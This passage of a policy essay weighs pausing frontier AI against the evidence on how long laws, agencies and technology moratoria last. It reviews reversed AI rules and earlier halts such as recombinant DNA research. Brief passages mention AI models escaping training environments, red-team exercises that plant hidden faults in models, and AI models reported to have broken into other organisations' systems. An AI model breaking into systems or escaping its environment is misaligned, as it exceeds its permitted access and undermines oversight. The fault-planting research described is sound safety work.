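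Carlsmith estimates that delaying superintelligence by another year is worthwhile if research during that year lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by enough. The threshold is about 0.1 percentage points for someone concerned with humanity's long-term survival, and about 1 point for someone who counts only people alive today. These figures assume that safe superintelligence would prevent the deaths of the roughly 0.75 per cent of people who die each year, and remove a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily meet the threshold for several years, though maybe not for decades, because they would make the easiest discoveries first. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for an extra year or two. By Carlsmith's estimate, two years of research would have to lower the risk by 0.2 to 2 points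 in total to justify the delay.

On this view, steady small reductions in risk are enough to justify waiting, whereas the two-period example required researchers to determine whether AI is safe or dangerous. But if people are going to build superintelligence eventually, even a very high risk is no reason to keep waiting once research stops reducing it. Carlsmith therefore criticises supporters of a pause who would lift it only after a formal proof of safety. His thresholds rest on assumed figures, and nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research lowers the risk.

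Carlsmith wants the time gained by slowing AI development used mainly for alignment research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. Regulators would therefore have to leave researchers enough chips and access to capable models. This is harder under an international agreement. To judge whether an American model was safe, inspectors would need to know how its developers had built it, and the United States would fear that some inspectors would pass that information to China.

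Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use a pause to enhance human intelligence first, because they doubt that people of present-day intelligence can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains. Under their plan, q depends mostly on progress in biology, and better AI models matter only as far as they speed up that progress.

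### Pausing now or later

If people can sustain only a short pause, they have to decide when to use it. Some want to wait for more capable models, which could do more of the safety research during the pause. They also worry that an early pause might look pointless and turn the public against later ones.

People who want an immediate pause reply that governments can't stop AI development at short notice, and that nobody can tell exactly when models become dangerous. They also expect a second pause to be easier than the first. The pandemic is a reason to doubt this, because governments got practice at imposing lockdowns but opponents also had time to organise.

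The August study offers evidence for both sides. Better models made new research possible, as those who want to wait would expect. But existing models can now do some of that research, so there is less to gain by waiting longer.

Suppose a one-year pause has a 30 per cent chance of yielding decisive knowledge if it begins now, and a 40 per cent chance if it begins next year, when models are better. Waiting improves the odds of learning in time only if the chance that somebody builds an uncontrollable system in the meantime is below 25 per cent. That calculation leaves out the harm such a system would do. If the harm is extinction, a 1 or 2 per cent chance that somebody builds one could easily outweigh the extra knowledge. In Gan's model, too, delaying the pause until models had improved was at best modestly better.

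A company or country that pauses alone has a better reason to delay its pause. It can pause only for as long as its lead over its rivals lasts, so it may want to save that time for the most dangerous stage. This reason no longer applies if its rivals pause too.

### Compute overhang

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause on training, so developers could quickly build models far stronger than any before once the pause ends. This stored-up potential is called a compute overhang. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years.

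Over shorter periods, algorithms matter more. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Combined with Belrose's figure for hardware, this means a dollar would buy nearly four times as much effective computing power after one year and about 14 times as much after two. After an 11-day pause, it would buy about 4 per cent more. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them, with fewer chips for experiments.

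An overhang could undo some of what researchers gained from the pause. Normally they can try a safety method on a slightly stronger model, see where it fails and adjust it. After a sudden jump, they would have to rely on methods tested only on much weaker systems. The methods in the August study worked on models several times larger, which is encouraging, but those models were still far from the frontier.

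Karnofsky worried that if a pause covered large training runs but not hardware or algorithms, progress afterwards might be "much faster than the default". His ideal pause would therefore also stop both the production of the best AI chips and work on algorithms that could significantly advance general AI. Another remedy is to end the pause gradually. Belrose thought developers would still gain computing power faster than without a pause, and she doubted politicians would manage a careful transition.

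The overhang can also help safety, as in Gan's model, where the extra chips go to safety research. Developers who catch up after a pause don't normally get further than they would have without one. The danger is that they catch up quickly, which leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes.

### What would settle the estimate

The evidence from 2026 suggests that q is high for narrow questions, such as whether a model can escape from a particular training environment, and for correcting known faults that researchers can score. It does not support a high q for whether people could control a system far stronger than today's. In the two-period example, with a loss of 100, waiting was worthwhile only if q exceeded about 89 per cent, and a value that high would be very hard to defend for a one-year pause. A larger loss would justify waiting at a much lower q.

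Researchers could narrow the range without waiting for a government pause by repeating the August study with older and newer models doing the research. If the newer models achieve little more than the older ones, a halt on training would sacrifice little knowledge. If they achieve much more, Belrose's argument still applies.

Another experiment would test whether lessons from existing models carry over to their successors. Researchers would develop a safety method on one generation of models and apply it unchanged to the next. If such methods kept working over several generations, a pause spent studying existing models would be much more valuable than if the methods kept failing.

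Faults that nobody has a test for are the hardest to study. One team could train a hidden fault into a model, and another could look for it without knowing what it was. If the second team usually found the fault, even as models became stronger, more time with existing models might be enough to show whether a system was safe to build on. Companies that pause could also say in advance what they hope to find out, and later publish whether they did.

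## Estimating whether a regulation will be repealed

If researchers find during a pause that frontier AI is safe, people benefit from the discovery only if the government then lifts the restriction. In the two-period example with a loss of 100, an 11 per cent chance that the government never lifts it (r) was enough to make waiting a mistake. AI rules are too new for us to estimate r from them, but political scientists have measured how long other laws, programmes and agencies last.

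### How fast rules accumulate

The Code of Federal Regulations contains the rules US federal agencies have in force. The RegData project measures its size by counting five expressions that usually signal a binding duty: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". According to the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026), which uses these counts to argue for deregulation, the total rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024, or 1.9 per cent a year.

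Other rich democracies show a similar pattern. Adam, Hurka, Knill and Steinebach (2019), in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap*, studied environmental and social policy in more than 20 OECD countries from 1976 to 2005. They counted each pairing of a target, such as a pollutant, with an instrument, such as a limit or a tax, and found that governments added far more pairings than they removed. They think much of this growth reflects progress and responds to voters' demands, though it overloads the officials who carry it out.

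Researchers can learn little about r from growth alone. The American count would rise by 1.9 per cent a year if agencies added 1.9 per cent to their restrictions and repealed none, or if they added 6.9 per cent and repealed 5 per cent. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to follow individual laws and agencies over time.

### How long laws and agencies survive

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organisations that existed inside US federal departments in 1923 and found 148 of them still there in 1973, a loss of about 3 per cent per decade. But Kaufman compared two snapshots, so he missed every agency that opened and closed between them. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis followed agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that about six in ten had closed by the end of that period. Neither figure gives r directly,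 because another agency often takes over a closed agency's rules.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) followed federal domestic programmes set up from 1971 onwards. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their result in an interview with the Niskanen Center, saying that a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 60 to 66 per cent of programmes get through the decade without either happening.

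LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* describes Jordan Ragusa's study of repeals of landmark US laws. He took a standard list of such laws passed between 1951 and 2006 and searched a legal database for later repeals. He counted a law as repealed once Congress had formally struck out at least one provision. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then fell steadily.

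Ragusa applied this model to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, soon after it passed in 2010. He estimated a 52 to 69 per cent chance of some repeal within a single two-year Congress, depending on who won the next elections. The estimates are so high because he assumed the law had about 1,300 provisions and counted the loss of any one as some repeal. The law survived more than 70 repeal attempts, but Scheffler (2024) describes how Congress and the courts removed or cut back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they had taken effect. Whether a researcher codes the law as repealed therefore depends on the definition of repeal.

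The definition may also explain an apparent disagreement about which laws last. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, looked at amendments and found that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Ragusa looked at repeals and found that laws passed under divided government last longer, although the difference appears only after enough years. An AI law with support from both parties might therefore need amending early but be hard to repeal later.

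European legislatures amend their laws sooner. Brenner and Fazekas (2021), in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?*, tracked 2,660 laws that France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom passed between 2006 and 2012. Legislators had amended 591 of them by the end of 2012, and the risk of amendment was highest in a law's first 20 to 30 months. Laws whose likely effects had been formally assessed had a 32 to 42 per cent lower rate of first amendment than other laws, though the study can't show that the assessments caused the difference. Good preparation could help both sound and mistaken rules last longer.

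Zach Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter?* provides the most direct evidence on whether a decision lasts. It covers more than 800 state policies that American voters accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Policies that narrowly passed should resemble those that narrowly failed, so later differences between the two groups probably result from the vote itself. A hundred years later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed.

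Critics of AI regulation can cite the 80 per cent figure. But more than 60 per cent of the policies that narrowly failed were still not law a century later, so a decision not to regulate can also last for generations. A legislature that narrowly rejects an AI safety rule shouldn't assume that its successors will soon reconsider it.

| Evidence | What counts as an ending | How many survived |
|---|---|---|
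| Kaufman | The organisation closes | 85 per cent over 50 years |
| Lewis | The agency closes | About 40 per cent of those created since 1946, by 1997 |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | The programme dies or changes form | 60 to 66 per cent over ten years |
| Freitas-Groff | The policy is no longer in force | Just under 80 per cent after 100 years |
| Brenner and Fazekas | Legislators amend the law for the first time | 78 per cent of laws up to seven years old |

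### Why rules persist

Repealing a law takes as many votes as passing one, but they are harder to get. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports that he and Nate Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than any other type of bill. He gives several reasons. People drafting a new law can add provisions to win over doubters, whereas a repeal offers a fixed choice between the law and whatever came before it. The party that passed the law will defend it as part of its reputation. And any committee, chamber or president with the power to block a bill can block a repeal, which leaves the existing law in place.

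People who benefit from a law organise to keep it. The gains from repeal may be larger in total but spread so thinly that few people campaign for them. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* describes an exception, the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, an entitlement that Congress passed in 1988 and repealed in 1989. Better-off pensioners had to pay a surcharge for the new benefits, so the people who lost from the law were the ones who organised.

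Companies may defend rules they once opposed. Suppose a licence costs an AI developer $100 million to obtain and $5 million a year to keep. Before it has a licence, the developer wants to stop the rule. Once it has paid the $100 million, which it can't recover, repeal would save it only $5 million a year and would let rivals enter without the upfront cost. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) makes the same point about regulated industries generally, following the economist George Stigler.

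Agency staff also have a reason to oppose repeal, because they would lose jobs and influence. Legislators often depend on agencies for evidence about whether a rule still works, and an AI licensing agency would probably hold most of the test results that showed whether licensing was still needed.

Freitas-Groff finds no sign that policies build up their own support over time. His data better fit the explanation that people stop thinking about an issue after the vote, and the rule stays because nobody raises it again. If he is right, an obscure reporting duty for AI companies could last for decades, while a ban on training frontier models would stay in the news and be easier to challenge. In his data, policies that directly affected more people or had more press coverage beforehand did persist less, but the difference was modest.

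Laws are usually repealed because of an election. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) presents Ragusa and Birkhead's data on major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals are most likely when the majority party is united and has recently regained power after a long time in the minority. In the model, a standard increase in party unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 per cent for the Republicans who took Congress in 1995 after decades out of power. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix mistakes.

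If repeals depend mainly on party politics, research proving that AI was safe might do little to hasten the end of a pause. Wartime laws are an exception, since Congress often repeals them soon after the war. But everybody can see when a war is over, while people might argue for years about whether AI had become safe.

### How airline regulation ended

In 1938 Congress put the airlines under a federal body that soon became the Civil Aeronautics Board. The board decided which companies could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Over the next forty years it admitted no new major airlines. The established companies had secure routes and little competition on price, so most wanted to keep the system.

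Federal airline regulation was vulnerable because it did not cover flights within a single state. Airlines that flew only inside California, and later Texas, charged about half as much as federally regulated airlines over similar distances. The lawyer Michael Levine drew attention to the Californian fares in 1965. Travellers and politicians could see what regulation was costing without relying on an economist's model.

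Even so, the system lasted another thirteen years. High inflation in the 1970s made cheaper fares a popular cause, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the board in 1975. Stephen Breyer organised them and later, as a judge, wrote about officials' reluctance to tear down what they have built. In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to run the board, and Kahn began allowing lower fares and new routes under the existing law. This removed much of the protection the airlines were fighting to keep, and United, the largest airline, came out in favour of deregulation.

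Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. The act phased out federal control of routes by the end of 1981 and of fares by 1983, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated both, closed at the start of 1985. Safety regulation, which belonged to a different agency, continued. To win over small towns that feared losing their flights, Congress also created a subsidy that was supposed to run for ten years, but the government was still paying it more than forty years later.

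The case shows that a harmful system can end even after an industry and a federal agency have formed around it. But if r measures failure to repeal within ten years of good evidence, airline regulation counts as a failure, because Levine's article came out in 1965, 13 years before deregulation. The reformers could also compare federally regulated fares with the lower fares on flights within California. A worldwide AI pause would leave no such comparison, though a national pause would leave other countries to compare with. Even then, the evidence would be weaker than it was for airlines, because travelers could see lower fares immediately, while a few years without a catastrophe abroad would not prove that frontier AI was safe.

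### What deregulation drives achieve

Early in 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to remove ten regulations for every new one. The White House office that oversees regulation later reported 646 deregulatory actions and five significant new regulations in eight months, with savings of $211.8 billion.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center reviewed these figures and found that they greatly overstate deregulation. Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations, and most of those deleted text that no longer had any effect. The agriculture department, for example, took credit for removing rules on tobacco programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. The Treasury claimed 61 per cent of the savings without repealing any regulations. It mainly declared old tax guidance obsolete, including guidance on provisions Congress had repealed long before.

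*Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the number of binding restrictions in the code fell by 9,751, or 0.87 per cent, in the administration's first year. If the number kept falling by that percentage each year, it would take about 80 years to halve. McLaughlin and Dariel Rozinsky also classified the administration's 2,334 final rules by what they did. They counted 481 as deregulatory, of which 162 were repeals and 128 were only delays.

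The drive was better at preventing new rules. Agencies issued 2,441 final rules in 2025, the lowest number on record, according to The Washington Times (2026). The slowdown continued this summer. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) lists 287 final rules in July, down from 326 a year earlier. An AI developer could expect a president like this to help more with avoiding new restrictions than with escaping existing ones.

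In 2022 the British government proposed that nearly all the EU law Britain had kept after leaving the European Union should lapse automatically at the end of 2023 unless ministers saved it. Officials were still finding more of these laws while Parliament debated the bill, and businesses objected to the uncertainty. In May 2023 ministers dropped the automatic expiry. They instead listed for revocation about 600 of the roughly 4,800 laws found by then, and many of the 600 were already redundant.

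### From survival rates to r

Survival rates do not measure r directly, because many surviving rules deserve to survive. Let s be the share of rules that last ten years and g the share that are still justified. If legislators repeal only unjustified rules, then

r = (s − g) / (1 − g).

Suppose 85 of every 100 rules last ten years, and 60 of the 100 are still justified. If all 15 repealed rules were unjustified, 25 of the 40 unjustified rules survive, so r is 62.5 per cent. If justified and unjustified rules are equally likely to be repealed, r is 85 per cent. Ragusa's finding that Congress rarely repeals laws to fix mistakes suggests that r is closer to 85 per cent.

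Amendments bias the estimate in the other direction. A legislature can leave an AI law in place but raise its computing threshold so far that no developer reaches it, and a study that counts only repeals would miss this. But studies that count every amendment as the end of a restriction underestimate r, because many amendments leave the restriction as strict as before or make it stricter.

Page counts are even less useful. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, includes notices and presidential documents as well as rules, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* explains. Agencies also have to publish their repeals there, so repeals add pages. The Code of Federal Regulations had 190,260 pages in 2023 and 190,627 in the latest count in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), which hardly reflects the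 fall in restrictions. Counting restrictions is better but still gives them all equal weight. A sentence banning all frontier training would add one to the total, while a rule about record-keeping might add fifty.

The ranges below are judgements about a contested US restriction whose reasons no longer apply. A restriction counts as lifted if an amendment removes its practical effect.

| Instrument | Chance that it is still in force ten years later (r) | Main reason |
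|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 10 to 40 per cent | A new president can revoke it alone |
| Agency rule | 40 to 80 per cent | Repeal needs a new rulemaking and may end up in court |
| Statute | 50 to 85 per cent | Repeal needs a majority that cares enough to act |
| Treaty | 40 to 90 per cent | One country can leave, but the others may stay bound |

Suppose that 80 to 90 per cent of statutes last a decade and that half are still justified. The formula gives an r of 60 per cent at the lower survival rate if legislators choose well which statutes to repeal, and 90 per cent at the higher rate if they choose at random. The range in the table is a little lower to allow for amendments.

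The figure for executive orders conflicts with a study, mentioned by Freitas-Groff, that found they were repealed at an even lower rate than the policies he tracked. But many orders are routine, and successors have no reason to revoke them. Contested orders are more likely to be revoked, because one party has held the White House for ten years in a row only once since 1953.

The treaty range is based on a few examples rather than a count. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each time six months after giving notice. A government can therefore leave quickly once it decides to, but both treaties had already lasted about thirty years.

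Every range except the one for executive orders lies well above the 11 per cent that made waiting a mistake when the loss was 100. But this comparison overstates the case against restriction, because r in that example meant that people never got the benefit. Airline regulation outlasted the evidence against it by more than ten years, but it did end. If an AI restriction ends in its fifteenth year instead of its tenth, people lose five more years of benefits, plus whatever they can't recover afterwards.

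## What has happened to AI rules so far

AI rules have so far been much less durable than other laws, which often outlast the reasons for them. Between 2023 and 2026, the bodies that imposed five prominent restrictions weakened or ended all five, two of them before they had applied to anyone.

| Restriction | Adopted | What it required | Weakened or ended | By whom and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
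| Italy's block on ChatGPT | March 2023 | OpenAI had to stop processing Italian users' data | Lifted in April 2023 | The regulator, because OpenAI met its conditions |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | AI developers had to test models and report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 | A new president, who saw it as a barrier to innovation |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | June 2024 | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight in areas such as hiring | Postponed in July 2026 | EU legislators, because technical standards were late and businesses wanted relief |
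| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Companies had to guard against discrimination by AI | Postponed in August 2025, replaced in May 2026 | The state legislature, under pressure from industry, the governor and Washington |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | Anthropic would stop development if its safeguards were inadequate | Dropped in February 2026 | Anthropic, to avoid falling behind competitors |

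### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a temporary limitation on ChatGPT on 30 March 2023 (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). Two weeks later, it published its terms for lifting the order (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to explain how it used personal data, give a valid legal basis for training on it, let people object, and ask users their age. ChatGPT was available again in Italy on 28 April (Associated Press, 2023).

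The block ended quickly because OpenAI could meet every condition within weeks. A requirement to prove that a frontier model is safe would be much harder to meet.

The Garante also lost some of its leverage when it lifted the block. OpenAI had until later to run a publicity campaign about its use of personal data and to set up a system for verifying ages. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging among other things that it had done neither. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the court held that the case belonged to the Irish regulator because OpenAI had gained a recognised European base in Ireland nine months before the fine. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in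 Europe* (2026) counts this as the only such fine over generative AI in Europe, so none remains in force.

### A US executive order and its successors

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed testing and reporting duties on AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. It also gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, such as requiring the Commerce Department to propose rules for checking the identity of foreign customers who rent American computing power (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to Counsel Stack. He later called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in his own order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

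The revocation was one line in a long list, and it did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done. Three days later, Trump told his advisers to review every action taken under the old order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of his policy (Federal Register, 2025). Many of the old order's deadlines for studies and pilot projects had passed in 2024, and revoking the order could not erase what officials had learned from them.

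The order's computing threshold has also outlasted it. Under the order, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a sufficiently powerful cluster counted as potentially useful for cyberattacks until the Commerce Department chose a better test. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, uses the same number to define which developers it covers.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on frontier models. According to Defense One (2026), it encourages but does not require companies to give the government access to a new model 30 days before its public release. The period was 90 days in an earlier outline. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled a stricter version because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness. The order also forbids agencies from requiring licences or advance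 approval. A later president could revoke that ban as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order, so it gives companies little long-term protection from overregulation.

### Two laws changed before they applied

The EU AI Act treats AI used in areas such as hiring and lending as high-risk. Most of the duties for such systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days before the first deadline. It moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not repeal the duties. It also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

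Colorado's legislators repealed their 2024 AI law outright. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or medical care. Companies had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Those using the AI also had to assess its effects each year and report any discrimination to the state's attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a report by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the later changes.

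Legislators tried and failed to amend the act during the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August. They agreed only to delay it from February to June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case. A bill to replace the act reached the Senate on 1 May and passed 34 to 1 on 7 May. The House passed it 57 to 6 two days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, before any court had ruled.

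From 1 January 2027, Colorado law requires companies to tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them. Anyone turned down can get an explanation, correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to review the decision. The state adopted detailed rules in November, but Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI has 28 days from their adoption to challenge them. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion.

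People disagree about whether Colorado retreated. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its effects on people. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) calls the change a clear retrenchment, though it warns that some of the new duties may be harder to carry out than the old ones. Each description fits part of the law, which no longer includes the duties meant to prevent discrimination in advance but keeps the right to challenge a decision afterwards. An estimate of the chance of repeal would have to treat these two parts separately.

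### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can withdraw its own promise without a vote or a court case. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that included a pledge to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

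Anthropic did pause some of its riskier work that summer after its models broke into other organisations' systems. It paused in response to that incident, without relying on the general pledge. This makes the pledge weak evidence about how easily governments repeal laws, but better evidence about whether a company will hold back alone while its rivals continue.

### Attempts to override the states

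The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws all at once with federal law, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

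In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy statement that would treat state AI laws like Colorado's as pre-empted where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this. By late November the administration's attempts to pre-empt state laws consisted of an executive order, a proposed framework for legislation and this draft statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

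Congress has considered narrower plans. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June to override state AI laws for three years. It led to the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on frontier developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year limit at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. With a temporary ban on rules, as with a temporary ban on AI, the harm may be done before the ban ends.

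In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is now rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* (PYMNTS) reports that the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, has also asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children.

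### The rules that legislators added or kept

The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, counted 131 state AI bills that became law in 2025. In 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Illinois has added its own law, SB 315. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

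New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version before signing it. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A study of repeals would miss this kind of change, because it happened before the bill became law.

The EU's Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but kept the rule that comes closest to a power to halt frontier AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and, if necessary, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

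### Are AI restrictions easy to undo?

On one reading, these cases support the argument for erring towards restriction. Governments and companies reversed five restrictions within about two and a half years of adopting them, and there is no example yet of an AI rule lasting for generations, as some people fear one will. Colorado's near-unanimous vote shows that even a statute can be reversed quickly once legislators agree, and AI companies have the money and motive to keep pressing for changes.

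But the five cases are prominent partly because people weakened the rules, so we can't infer much from them about what share of all AI rules will last. Most of the 131 state laws from 2025 have attracted no such attention. Who tries to remove a rule also matters. In all five cases, the body that adopted the restriction, or a successor with the same powers, changed it. The president and much of the industry have tried to remove rules that others adopted, and Congress has so far refused to help them. Their lawsuits may have made Colorado act sooner, but Polis had wanted changes from the start.

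The laws were also young. Colorado replaced its act after 24 months, and the EU amended its own after 25. Brenner and Fazekas found that a first amendment is most likely in this period, so these two cases may be typical. Neither law had created the groups that usually defend a rule. No company had paid for a licence that kept its rivals out, and no large agency depended on the high-risk duties for its budget. A system that had licensed frontier models for ten years would have both kinds of defender.

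A ban adopted after a disaster would also differ because voters would remember the reason for it. Even without a catastrophe, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Politicians loosened most of these rules when few voters cared much about AI, and they may find loosening rules harder from now on.

Only Italy's regulator lifted its restriction because the company had dealt with the problem. Biden's order ended after an election, the EU's duties were delayed because preparations were late, and Anthropic dropped its pledge because of competition. None of these changes followed a discovery that AI was safe. The cases suggest that people abandon AI restrictions easily, but not that they do so at the right time.

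That weakens both the case for a pause and the case against one. In the two-period example with a loss of 1,000, a 10 per cent chance that a restriction collapses immediately lowers its value from 9 to 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 82 = −0.1. The restriction is still far better than no restriction, but slightly worse than a ban that nobody can lift, which is worth 0.

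## Technology moratoria that ended and those that did not

No government or company has yet halted frontier AI for long enough to show how a lasting halt would end, but there have been moratoria on other technologies. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett distinguishes moratoria that end quickly from those that later become indefinite legal bans. His examples of short moratoria include the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 halt on gain-of-function research and the FDA's 2013 partial halt on genetic screening. His lasting bans are those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and germline editing.

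Barnett gives each example only a few words, and the nuclear one fits his scheme badly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958, but the moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. A 1963 treaty replaced it with a narrower ban, which covered tests in the air, under water and in space but left underground tests legal.

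The six cases below include three of Barnett's examples, the German nuclear moratorium, which he discusses separately, and two others.

| Halt | Began | Stated condition for ending it | How long it lasted | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Seven months for most work | Scientists agreed on precautions | US guidelines, still in force in 2026 |
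| US funding of gain-of-function research | October 2014 | A new federal policy | 38 months | The government adopted a review procedure | Case-by-case review, then a new halt in 2025 |
| EU approval of genetically modified crops | October 1998 | Rules on labelling and tracing | Five and a half years | The EU adopted the rules, under trade pressure | National bans on growing the crops |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1973 | None | 53 years so far | Nothing yet, though the president has ordered repeal | The ban, with permits for test flights |
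| German nuclear power | March 2011 | A three-month limit | Three months | A law to close every plant | No working reactors since April 2023 |
| Human germline editing | Before 2000 in some countries | None in most laws; scientists ask for safety and wide public agreement | Continuing | Nothing | National bans |

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off some experiments joining DNA from different organisms. The experiments would have given bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. The signatories feared that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

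About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They still advised against the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines for the researchers it funded. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval.

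Non-scientists have also ended a moratorium. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, then extended the halt by another three. After a panel of residents studied the question, the council let the work go ahead under a local law.

The guidelines have lasted far longer than the moratorium. Institutions that take NIH money for this research must still register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents within 30 days, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines, which are nearly 50 years old. The new policy would cover all biohazards but remove some paperwork for low-risk research.

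### Gain-of-function research

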